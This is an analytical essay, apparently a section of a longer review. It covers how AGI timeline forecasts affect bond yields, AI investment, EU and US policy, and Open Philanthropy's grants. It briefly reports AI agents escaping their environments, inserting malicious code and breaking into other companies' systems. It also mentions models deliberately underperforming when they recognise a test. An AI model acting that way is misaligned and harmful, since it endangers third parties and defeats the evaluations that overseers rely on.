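The general alarm didn't last. By the end of April, Flight (2026), who wrote Citadel's rebuttal, described in *The Economics of Intelligence* early signs that investors were moving away from the view that AI would displace workers en masse. In June, Citrini (2026) itself wrote in *Macro Memo* that it expected the rally in US shares to continue. A rally in the whole market doesn't show that the card and software companies recovered, though, because it could have come mostly from companies that sell chips and computing.

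### What interest rates should reveal

Share prices are a poor guide to expected AGI dates because AI can help some companies at the expense of others. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposes using real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates instead. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer later or to die soon, so they would lend only at higher rates. If investors expected transformative AI, long-term real rates should therefore be high whether they expected it to go well or badly.

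The standard formula is

r = δ + γg

In the formula r = δ + γg, r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. δ is the rate at which people discount the future, including any yearly chance of extinction, and γ is how fast extra money loses value to people as they get richer. The formula comes from comparing a unit of consumption today with what it would grow to by next year if saved. An extra unit is worth c^(−γ) to someone who consumes c, so a unit next year is worth exp(−δ − γg) times as much as one today. Saving and spending are equally attractive only when interest exactly offsets this difference.

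With δ at 1%, γ at 1 and expected growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If everyone expected 10% growth, it would be 11%. If they expected 2% growth and a 2% chance of extinction each year, it would be 5%.

Chow and colleagues first set out the argument in a forum post. They noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or the markets were badly wrong.

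However, the test is less sensitive when investors are unsure. For example, growth might either stay at 2% or jump to 10% after ten years because of AI. For a 30-year bond, the formula gives a yield of 3% if investors rule out the jump and 8.3% if they are certain of it. If they give the jump a 50% chance, the yield is only 4.7%, well below the midpoint of 5.7%, and at a 10% chance it is 3.3%. The yield stays low because the bond's payment is worth more to its owner if growth stays slow, so that outcome has more influence on the price. A low rate is therefore good evidence against investors being nearly certain of AGI, but weak evidence against their giving it a 10% chance.

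Other objections concern the theory. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth can take different forms. If growth meant new products, such as a treatment that added decades to life, people might want to save more to afford them. People who fear extinction also probably wouldn't borrow heavily, since they would have to repay the loan if they survived.

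*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), however, models households that compete to own wealth before AI arrives, and interest rates in the model still rise well before any breakthrough. If the model is right, low rates are stronger evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI soon.

### Bond yields around model releases

Chow and colleagues studied the level of interest rates, which also depends on many things unrelated to AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) avoids this problem by studying changes in rates. It measures how US government bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model.

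Bond yields fell around the releases of new AI models, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields should have risen if the releases had made investors expect AGI sooner. The fall began before the releases, possibly because some outsiders had early access to the models.

The study also used a published timeline, Metaculus forecasters' median date for general AI, to classify the releases. The date moved earlier around 17 of them and later around 13, and yields fell clearly only around the 17. To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After correcting for the number of bonds they had tested, the probability of a result this extreme by chance was 0.7% for a window of 15 trading days on each side, and 4% for 30 days. A second test, which allows for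 one company's release prompting another's, gave 3% and 12%, so the result is convincing for the shorter window but less so for the longer one.

This doesn't show that bond traders follow Metaculus, because traders and forecasters could both have been reacting to the model. Andrews and Farboodi expect forecasters to react more slowly than traders.

With γ set to 2, the standard formula implies that the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, by 0.098 percentage points. It seems odd that impressive new models would make investors more pessimistic about growth, though a model that behaved well might have reassured some of them about extinction.

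Economists have proposed several other explanations for the fall in yields. AI's gains may go to people who own shares, while the people whose saving sets bond prices expect to lose out. Or the gains may go to the rich, who save more and want somewhere safe to put it. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether the fall means lower growth expectations. Faster growth would raise tax revenue and make government debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of insurance against a US default, which is weak evidence against this explanation, but that insurance covered only five years and the effect on yields was clearest in longer bonds.

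*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) reports that yields fell around releases of models that companies kept closed but rose around releases of models that anyone could download. This difference is hard to explain if yields respond only to the expected date of AGI.

Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from this work. When the first version came out, Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No" because yields had fallen instead of rising. In the July 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi concluded that investors do take the possibility seriously, because yields had moved at all. The second conclusion is safer because it doesn't depend on why yields fell, but it doesn't show which year investors have in mind.

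### Fast AI progress with ordinary growth

All of these tests assume that someone who expects powerful AI soon also expects very fast growth or disaster, but many economists expect neither. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. It used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 like those in the institute's expert panel. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

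The economists put the combined chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61%, including 14% for rapid progress. Yet their median forecast for annual growth was 2.5%, barely above the recent rate of 2.4%. The table shows how much the median forecasts rose when people assumed the rapid scenario.

| Group | Growth in 2045–2049, overall forecast | Growth in 2045–2049 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
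| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |

The economists' most common reason was that new technologies spread slowly. Electricity and personal computers took decades to show up in productivity figures. Others mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

With γ at 1, the economists' extra percentage point of growth would raise real interest rates by one point even if investors were certain of rapid progress. At a 14% chance, the rise would be about a seventh of a point, too small to distinguish from ordinary bond market movements. An investor could therefore accept an early date for very capable AI and still be willing to hold a 30-year bond at a low rate. Low rates are evidence against explosive growth and extinction, and only indirectly against short timelines.

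Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they had different views of how fast AI would improve. This suggests that most of the disagreement would remain even if everyone expected the same arrival date. The median forecasts don't show how uncertain the economists were. Their pooled distributions for the rapid scenario gave about a 10% chance of growth above 8.4% in the late 2040s. The economists also answered before METR's report on Anthropic and the rest of the year's news.

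### Whether timelines drive AI investment

AI spending looks more consistent with expectations of transformative AI than bond yields do. Citadel Securities put AI investment in early 2026 at about $650 billion, or 2% of US output. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 model by Wachter and Wachter in which spending on this scale, together with the industry's forecasts, implies that companies expect high growth, though with great uncertainty.

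The most direct link between a published date and an investment is Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, which shares the name of his essay making the case for AGI by 2027. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of the year, compared with about 6% for the S&P 500. It had bet on companies that would benefit from AI development, such as chip-makers and power suppliers. The returns are good evidence that Aschenbrenner foresaw the spending boom, but they don't show that AGI will arrive by 2027, because shares in power suppliers rise when companies build data centres whether or not AGI follows. The fund's backers may also have trusted his judgement about companies rather than the date.

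AI companies have also used dates to raise money. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for others to catch up, which gave them a reason to invest immediately. When Sam Altman announced OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, he also described data-centre commitments of about $1.4 trillion. The target gave a reason to buy the computers, which in turn made it look achievable.

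Forecast dates for AGI matter most to investors in data centres that would lose money without it. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, its chips last five years, and it earns $1.5 billion a year after running costs. It would lose $2.5 billion over its life. If AGI tripled its earnings, it would break even (ignoring interest) as long as AGI arrived within about four years, so its investors would care a great deal whether AGI was expected in 2029 or 2032. If it earned $2.5 billion a year without AGI, it would make a profit anyway, and they could ignore timelines. Outsiders rarely know which kind of data centre a company is building.

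Early forecast dates and heavy spending can each lead to the other, but changes in forecasts provide a rough test of whether the dates drive the spending. In 2025, several well-known forecasters moved their dates later, while the largest technology companies kept raising their spending. This suggests that published dates were not the main reason for the increases, although companies had ordered many of the data centres before the forecasts changed, and some executives still expected transformative AI early.

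A cleaner test would use a date that moved for reasons unrelated to developments in AI, as Lifland's partly did in July 2025 after the corrections to the timelines model. Investors learned nothing new about the technology from those corrections, so any fall in spending plans would have suggested that the date itself affected investment. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its planned spending for the year from $75 billion to $85 billion that month, though its managers had probably never heard of the corrections.

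## Effects on governments

Governments react to forecasts more slowly than investors do, but they publish speeches, consultations and budgets that show some of their reasoning. These records allow a rough ranking of how far a forecast has got inside a government:

1. An official read it.
2. An official cited it in public.
3. Officials changed the reasons they gave for a policy because of it.
4. Officials made a different decision because of it.

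Claims that a timeline has influenced policy usually rest on evidence that officials read or cited it. Evidence that it changed a decision is much rarer, because showing this requires knowing roughly what the government would have done otherwise, and politicians often find new reasons for things they already meant to do. Influence can also go unrecorded, since an official may act on a forecast and never mention it.

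### The European Commission's "next year"

In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, Ursula von der Leyen (2025), president of the European Commission, used a date for AI to argue for a more flexible EU budget. She said on 20 May 2025 that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but that the Commission now expected this "already next year", meaning 2026. She complained that the EU commits 90% of its budget from the start and that the flexible part is worth less than 4%. She cited AI, along with storms, floods and heatwaves, as an example of why planners can't know what they will need. Her argument required only a large change in expectations, and a new date of 2030 would have supported it almost as well because the next budget runs from 2028 to 2034.

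The older date was reasonable when the EU settled its current budget in 2020, since Cotra's median was then around 2050 and the Metaculus median was even later.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the basis of the new date and got an answer about three months later. Accounts of that answer differ. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) names three chief executives as the sources: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip-maker Nvidia. L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech*, an Italian article that links to the Commission's answer, adds the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the scientific literature and the professional knowledge of the Commission's staff. The Italian account is more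 detailed, so Bengio was probably on the list.

Bengio's presence would weaken the complaint that the Commission had listened only to people with a commercial interest, but it would give the date little support. His best-known estimate, from 2023, was 5 to 20 years for superhuman AI. Amodei's forecast fits far better, because in January 2025 he had said 2026 or 2027, although "next year" leaves out 2027.

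The answer may not show where the sentence came from. The ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman that ChatGPT had generated at least one link in the answer, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. The Commission replied that its staff use AI in their daily work, always with human oversight. If officials used a chatbot to find sources, they could have been looking for support for a line a speechwriter had already written.

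On 10 November 2025, 73 scientists sent von der Leyen a letter asking her to withdraw the statement, and more than 200 people had signed it within days. *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (peberanek, 2025) reproduces part of the letter, in which they dismiss the executives' forecasts as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) overstated von der Leyen's claim, reporting that she said AI would "reach" human-level reasoning when she had said "approach".

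In RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a Commission spokesperson gave a milder version of the President's claim. The spokesperson said the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the next year, only pointing out that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested and that responsible planners prepare for different scenarios. This position is sensible but hard to reconcile with the President's words, "we expect this to happen already next year".

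The Commission's grounds in May 2025 were poor, regardless of whether it turned out to be right. Three of the four people named run companies that gain from high expectations of AI. The Commission could have cited the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which gave a median of 2047 for machines that outdo people at every task, or the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which Bengio chaired and which described how far experts disagree about the pace of progress. Listening to executives wasn't absurd, since Todd later found them only slightly too optimistic, but no account of the Commission's answer mentions that it checked their record or allowed for their interests.

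The statement has held up better than the scientists' description of it as "inaccurate". By September 2026 AI was scoring 94% on FrontierMath, and OpenAI had published its solution to a Millennium Prize problem, so "approach" understated AI's progress in mathematical reasoning. Some critics took the statement as a forecast of AGI, and with less than four weeks of 2026 left, that forecast looks wrong. Even where the statement was right, that doesn't show its sourcing was sound, because the same sources would have led to the same sentence if progress had stalled.

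### What the date changed in Brussels

Two months after the speech, the Commission proposed a €2 trillion budget for 2028 to 2034. Von der Leyen, in *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*, called it "more strategic, more flexible". Euronews' *Von der Leyen launches hugely increased €2 trillion EU budget* (2025) gave unforeseen crises as the reason for the flexibility. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine had already shown the need for it, and the Commission had criticized the budget's rigidity in a paper in February 2025, three months before the speech. The AI date became one of the reasons officials gave, but there is no sign that it changed the size or design of the budget.

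Shrishak and Birhane (2025) argue in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that the influence is wider. Shrishak works for the ICCL and signed the letter. Their best evidence is the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission said it expected the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also object to an EU goal of tripling data-centre capacity within five to seven years, and to GPT@EC, the Commission's own AI project, which will cost about €7 million over three years. *A Br(AI)ghter Future for the EU?* (2026), from the Polish think-tank PISM, also describes the 2025 strategy as an attempt to develop AGI. So official plans do reflect expectations of AGI. But the Commission published the AI Continent plan in April 2025, before the speech, and a government can want data centres or an office chatbot without expecting AGI.

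However, on 19 November 2025, nine days after the scientists' letter, the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It probably would not have done so if it had really expected human-level AI in 2026.

In September 2026 von der Leyen again relied on chief executives, this time for advice to slow down. *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech Ambitions* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes her as saying that if the people developing the technology are clear, "then we should be too". *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union address* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces her call to "pace the frontier" to an essay that Amodei had published four days earlier, although AI company employees had given their July open letter almost the same title. Cori Crider of the Future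 of Tech Institute was unhappy to hear Amodei's rhetoric "being copied almost wholesale".

This speech had some support that the budget speech lacked, because von der Leyen also cited AI agents that had escaped their environments and inserted malicious code. People who distrust every executive can still look into those incidents. In response, she promised a meeting with the major AI labs but gave no date. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found it ironic that she praised guardrails while the Commission was loosening its digital rules.

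Other European action in 2026 also seems to have responded to visible risks rather than a forecast year. In July the Commission set up a team of 38 officials. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) presents the team as an answer to those risks.

On 30 November, von der Leyen and her envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, presented a strategic plan that again included dates. According to Gaveas (2026), in *Στη φον ντερ Λάιεν η έκθεση για τον μετασχηματισμό οικονομίας και κοινωνίας*, the plan has ten measures with a horizon of 2030, and the next 12 to 18 months are critical. That period ends between November 2027 and May 2028. This deadline for European action implies no particular date for AGI, but it will be easy to confuse with AGI forecasts because the dates are so close.

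### Timelines in Washington

JD Vance, the US vice president, is probably the most senior official known to have read a timeline scenario. In May 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027* and worried about the subject. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. His answer did not depend on the scenario's date, and it suggests that he, like many readers, may have taken the scenario mainly as a warning about competition with China.

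The evidence in this case shows only that Vance read the forecast and mentioned it in public. More than a year later, The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026) found it unclear how his views might translate into policy. It quoted Nathaniel Persily of Stanford, who said that no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on jobs.

In March 2025, Anthropic gave the White House a date for powerful AI when it answered a request for advice on a national AI plan. Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". By "powerful AI" it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines and can work on their own for days or weeks. In its public announcement of the submission, Anthropic wrote that it *expected* such systems "in late 2026 or early 2027". It credited this forecast to Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving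 Grace*, which about five months earlier had described 2026 only as an early possibility and said that powerful AI might take much longer.

*Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, a reader's summary, reports that the company asked for government testing of models, stronger export controls, better security at AI labs and 50 gigawatts of power for AI, about 4% of US grid capacity. The forecast date matters most for the power request, because a government that expects powerful AI in 2027 has to start building at once, while testing models for dangerous abilities makes sense on almost any timeline.

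The administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* claimed that many of the recommendations reflected its submission. Some may, but President Trump had ordered a plan in January, and thousands of others had also sent advice, many of whom wanted more power stations. The plan's case rested on a race for global dominance. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) describes a series of near-term goals and says the plan was not "an exercise in vague future modelling". The recommendations overlapped with Anthropic's, but there is little sign that Anthropic's forecast date persuaded anybody.

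On 30 September 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo testified to the Senate Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census, according to AI Futures Project. Testimony puts a forecaster on the official record, but it doesn't mean that a senator has given the forecast as a reason for a bill. A forecast date can also become outdated soon after a hearing. Kokotajlo's latest published median for a superhuman AI researcher was then the end of 2028, but within six weeks the project's team expected one in 2027. Senators had reason to invite him regardless of either date, because OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems that summer.

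The clearest American decision involved an existing model. In June 2026, US authorities forced Anthropic to block access to its latest models over national security concerns, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be strong partners in AI*. Anthropic and its partners had said that its Mythos model could search vast amounts of code on its own and chain together previously unknown security flaws. Anthropic's forecast fifteen months earlier had not led to any government action as drastic.

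Amodei's own proposals rely less on dates than Anthropic's submission did. In the September essay, as Stanciuc reports, Amodei urged competing labs to slow their progress, let outside evaluators work inside them, and seek an antitrust exemption so that they could coordinate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. Once a developer had a much stronger model, it would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using that model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. None of these proposals depends on AGI arriving in a particular year.

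Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The charge has some merit, because a large lab can afford resident evaluators more easily than a small one. But a power to block risky training would probably first affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Sacks, like the scientists who wrote to von der Leyen, objects to the source's interests, so a better forecast wouldn't address his objection.

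American opponents of a slowdown also argue that it could give China an advantage. The strength of this objection depends on the size of the American lead rather than the date of AGI. A 90-day delay would use up about a quarter of a one-year lead, but all of a three-month lead.

### 1954 and 2027 as military deadlines

Defence planners were naming years of danger long before AI forecasters did. In April 1950 a group of officials led by Paul Nitze of the State Department gave President Truman a secret report, NSC-68, that called for a rapid military build-up. They estimated that the Soviet Union would have about 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, enough for a devastating surprise attack on the United States. Planners came to call 1954 the "year of maximum danger" because the Soviets would be able to launch such an attack by then, though the officials didn't predict that they would.

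Truman had been holding defence spending to about $13 billion a year, and he first responded to the report by asking what its programme would cost. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. Truman approved the report's conclusions that September, and Congress eventually provided about $48 billion for the fiscal year.

Many historians think the Korean War did more than the report to increase military spending. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1980 that the large budgets would not have come without the war. Benjamin Fordham argues instead that senior officials had already decided to rearm and then used the war to win support. In neither account was the 1954 date a major cause. The report probably mattered because it gave officials a programme that was ready when the war came.

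The deadline was also easy to change. After China entered the Korean War, planners brought their target for readiness forward from 1954 to 1952. In 1953, President Eisenhower dropped the idea of a danger year in favour of spending that the country could sustain for decades. Defence spending fell from about $53 billion that year to $43 billion in 1955, though much of the drop was due to the end of the fighting.

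The military's 2027 date began on 9 March 2021, when Admiral Philip Davidson, then in charge of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Chinese threat to Taiwan was "manifest during this decade, in fact, in the next six years". He didn't name a year in that sentence, but other people added six to 2021 and got 2027, the centenary of the Chinese army, for which China's leaders had already set modernisation goals. In 2023 the director of the CIA, William Burns, said that Xi Jinping had told the army to be ready to invade by 2027, but stressed that Xi had not necessarily decided to invade. As with 1954, people often treated the date by which an attack would be possible as the date when it would happen.

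Historians can't yet say much about the effect on budgets, because most of the internal records are still secret. The public figures suggest there may have been one. Congress raised its authorisation for the Pacific Deterrence Initiative, which funds forces in the region, from about $2 billion for 2021 to about $7 billion for 2022 and more than $11 billion for 2023. But Congress had created the initiative before Davidson spoke, and some of the money was for things the Pentagon would have bought anyway. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave legislators another reason to spend. Davidson also had an interest in sounding urgent, since his command was asking for about $27 billion over six years.

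Officials who already had 2027 in mind may have taken forecasts of AGI that year as confirmation, but the two dates arose almost independently, so their agreement is not evidence for either.

### Rules that wait for a capability

A government can avoid relying on a forecast year by making its rules depend on what AI can do. Holden Karnofsky called such rules "if-then commitments" in a 2024 paper. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer must protect it against theft to a set standard before using it further. The rule imposes little burden if the ability arrives late, and it still applies if the ability arrives earlier than expected.

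The EU's AI Act ties some duties to the amount of computation used to train a model, rather than to a forecast date. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Developers can count operations fairly easily and estimate the total before training starts. But the count is only a rough measure of ability, and it gets less accurate as algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations when legislators wrote the law could be matched two years later with only about 1.1 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold.

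Regulators can test the ability directly, but the results may be unreliable. Testers may not find the instructions that bring out a model's best performance, and a model that recognises a test may do worse on purpose. A company that runs its own tests also has a reason not to test thoroughly. A rule of this kind would need clear red lines and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked both.

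The wording of a trigger also leaves room for evasion. Amodei's waiting period would begin with a "much stronger" model. If the law defined that as twice the previous model's score on some scale, a company could release four models in a row, each 1.5 times as strong as the last, without ever having to wait. The fourth would be about five times as strong as the model the company started with. Measuring from the last model that completed a waiting period would prevent this, provided the scale was still meaningful at higher scores.

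The most serious weakness is that a trigger may leave too little time to respond. In April 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that the length of coding task AI can complete was doubling every four months. Suppose a ministry needs two years to hire and train inspectors, and wants them ready before AI can do a month of expert work, or about 160 hours. Two years is six doublings, so the ministry would have to start when AI could only complete tasks of about two and a half hours, 1/64 as long. Few voters would see a reason for alarm then. A trigger set that early would also go off many times for systems that never became dangerous, and legislators might stop paying attention.

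Governments still need a forecast of how fast AI will improve to choose how early to set the trigger. A government could use the early end of the forecast range to decide when to hire inspectors, because hiring is cheap and easy to reverse, and use test results to decide when to restrict a developer.

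## Effects on research funders, careers and the public

A charitable foundation can act on a forecast without a vote or a new law, so a published date could change its grants faster than a government's budget. The main public argument about whether this has happened concerns Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the forecast Ajeya Cotra wrote there in 2020. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* put the foundation's money at $20 billion, probably most of the money in AI safety, so other funders could not easily have made up for its mistakes.

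### How Cotra reached 2050

Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that would make the economy grow ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. In an interview for Filan's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra explained how the forecast compared computers with brains. A synapse fires about once a second, and if each firing counts as one to ten elementary calculations, a human brain does about 10¹⁵ calculations per second. Cotra guessed that a transformative model would need about ten times that many, because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than evolution's. Training it would take 10³¹ to 10³⁸ calculations, depending on how it learned. Other biological comparisons gave lower and higher figures, and Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* notes that Cotra reserved a 10% probability that all of them were much too low.

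In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave the 2020 results as roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. That median was the middle of a very wide range, because the estimates covered about 22 orders of magnitude. At the 3.6-fold yearly growth in computation that Cotra expected, each factor of ten takes about 1.8 years, so the full range takes about 40.

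By then Cotra had moved to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and a median of about 2040. The most important reason was that AI able to automate AI research now seemed enough to transform the world, which was a lower bar than before. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a 10% chance that AI research would need no humans by the end of 2026.

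When Cotra first posted the *Draft report on AI timelines*, she asked readers not to spread its key charts on social media, partly because the conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". Five years later, people were arguing about whether those conclusions had become the institutional view.

### Yudkowsky's charge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long warned that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. In December 2025 he posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, which asked readers to correct him if he was wrong. He believed that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists at Oxford had expected AGI in about 30 years and had put the risk of catastrophe far too low. He also believed that these views "were in control of funding" and that the foundation had promoted them at the expense of views he considered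 saner.

As part of his evidence, Yudkowsky recalled the foundation's staff telling him that MIRI, if it wanted money, should address the outlook represented by Cotra's forecast and by a Joseph Carlsmith report that put the risk at about 5%. He wanted cases from before ChatGPT in which people with shorter timelines, or a higher estimate of the risk, had controlled substantial funding. He said in advance that he would not be impressed to hear that staff had discussed other views.

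He also did not accept the 10% chance of early arrival as a defence. He compared it to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship telling the passengers that the ship has a 10% chance of taking on enough water to sink within a week. On this view, a moderate figure from a respected source can do harm by persuading people who were about to act that they can wait.

### The replies

One commenter, who knew a little more about the foundation than was public, agreed that "~30 year median timelines" was a fair summary of its view in 2020, but thought this had made little difference to grants for technical research. Funders almost always prefer to prepare for AI arriving soon, because they have more influence over what happens in that case.

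Whether that argument works depends on how much more influence they have. Suppose p is the chance of early arrival, and a dollar spent preparing for it does L times as much good, if AI does come early, as a dollar spent preparing for late arrival does if AI comes late. Preparing for early arrival is the better use of money when pL is greater than 1 − p, or

L > (1 − p)/p

L has to be above 5.7 with Cotra's 2020 estimate of a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, but only above 1.9 with the 2022 estimate of 35%. A funder who thinks L is 10 would make the same grants in both years, while one who thinks it is 3 would switch. So the commenter is right if the advantage of early work is very large, but if L is between 1.9 and 5.7, the change in forecast changes which grants a funder should make.

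Open Philanthropy had also committed to AI before Cotra's forecast. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, announced that it planned to make AI risk a major priority that year. In a passage that another commenter quoted to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky wrote that AI would probably have been a focus area anyway, but that a more than 10% chance of transformative AI before 2036 was an important reason for making it such a high priority. Open Philanthropy repeated the 2036 figure in a note on what it meant by transformative AI.

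Cotra similarly told Filan that spending depended most on whether transformative AI had a plausible chance, in the "tens of percent", of arriving within 10 to 20 years. Cotra said that if she had found no plausible way for it to arrive within 30 years, the foundation would have talked much less about AI and become more interested in projects that take a generation to produce results, such as working with high-school students or trying to influence political parties.

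This is good evidence that the foundation relied more on the early part of the range than on the median. But it only partly answers Yudkowsky, because both numbers came from the same forecast. A 15% chance by 2036 barely reaches the "tens of percent", and Cotra more than doubled that estimate within two years.

Staff also disagreed with one another. The commenter who quoted Karnofsky said many of them had median timelines of less than 30 years. The commenter also believed that most of the AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky had called his own views "fairly representative, but not perfectly representative" of the views of colleagues working on AI.

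But Karnofsky helped to run the foundation, and Cotra's work clearly influenced him. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* he called it the "biggest non-trust-based input" into his thinking about timelines, though people he trusted may have influenced him even more. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines* found that six of the nine sources in the table summarising his case were the foundation's own analyses, so his evidence seems to have come from a narrow set of sources. Karnofsky did say, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, that he used the method to set limits rather than to pick a year.

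The charge fits Oxford less well. Eight staff members of the university's Future of Humanity Institute wrote down their timelines in a 2017 exercise. One of them reported that the medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Five of the eight medians were 2034 or earlier, long before Cotra's.

### Whether the forecast displaced better ones

Kokotajlo has said he sees his work on short timelines as building on Cotra's. He remembers changing the inputs to values he thought were better and getting a median of about 2030. If so, Cotra's forecast gave at least one person with earlier dates a clearer way to argue for them. Yudkowsky, however, argued in the discussion of his post that if the same method gives 2030 as easily as 2050, people are probably choosing a date by intuition and then looking for inputs that produce it.

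Astral Codex Ten judged in 2026 that Yudkowsky had been basically right to expect AGI before 2050, although the new kind of AI he thought might bring it forward had not appeared. It also found that dropping the strangest biological comparisons would barely have changed the forecast. Since the main error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress, anyone who had looked harder at that input could have made a better version of the same forecast.

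Researchers may also have adjusted their views to suit the foundation. The first commenter, who had worked at a research centre it funded, remembered a foundation employee refusing to give an opinion because they didn't want grantees to copy the foundation's beliefs. The commenter thought people deferred to the foundation mostly because of its reputation for careful thinking. Yudkowsky replied that applicants know where their money comes from without being told. Such applicants are planning around what the funder expects, perhaps without believing it, rather than deferring to its judgment, but both behaviours would produce the same research proposals.

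### What grant records could settle

Most people in this dispute argued from memory, but records of grants to MIRI help test one of their claims. A commenter recalled the foundation writing that it could have given MIRI between $500,000 and $1.5 million, but chose the lower figure because of the signal a grant would send. It later gave MIRI much more, including about $7.7 million in 2020. These grants are hard to reconcile with the idea that people with Yudkowsky's views got no serious money, though they don't show that those people had any say over other grants.

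A fuller study would classify each AI grant by how soon the work could produce results. If the foundation based its spending on Cotra's median, the share going to slow projects should have risen after September 2020 and fallen after August 2022, when she brought the median a decade closer. ChatGPT came out three months after that second date, so a fall would be much harder to attribute to the median than the earlier rise. Internal notes would show whether staff gave a date as a reason for a decision. Rejected applications would be the best test of Yudkowsky's charge, because they would show whether the foundation turned people down for expecting AGI too soon, though no record would include the projects that researchers never proposed.

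Cotra's own account suggests that the 2022 revision had little effect on budgets. In theory it should have moved money from other causes, such as biosecurity, to AI, but the foundation had too few people to find and assess grants, so it already could not spend as much on AI as it wanted.

### Career advice

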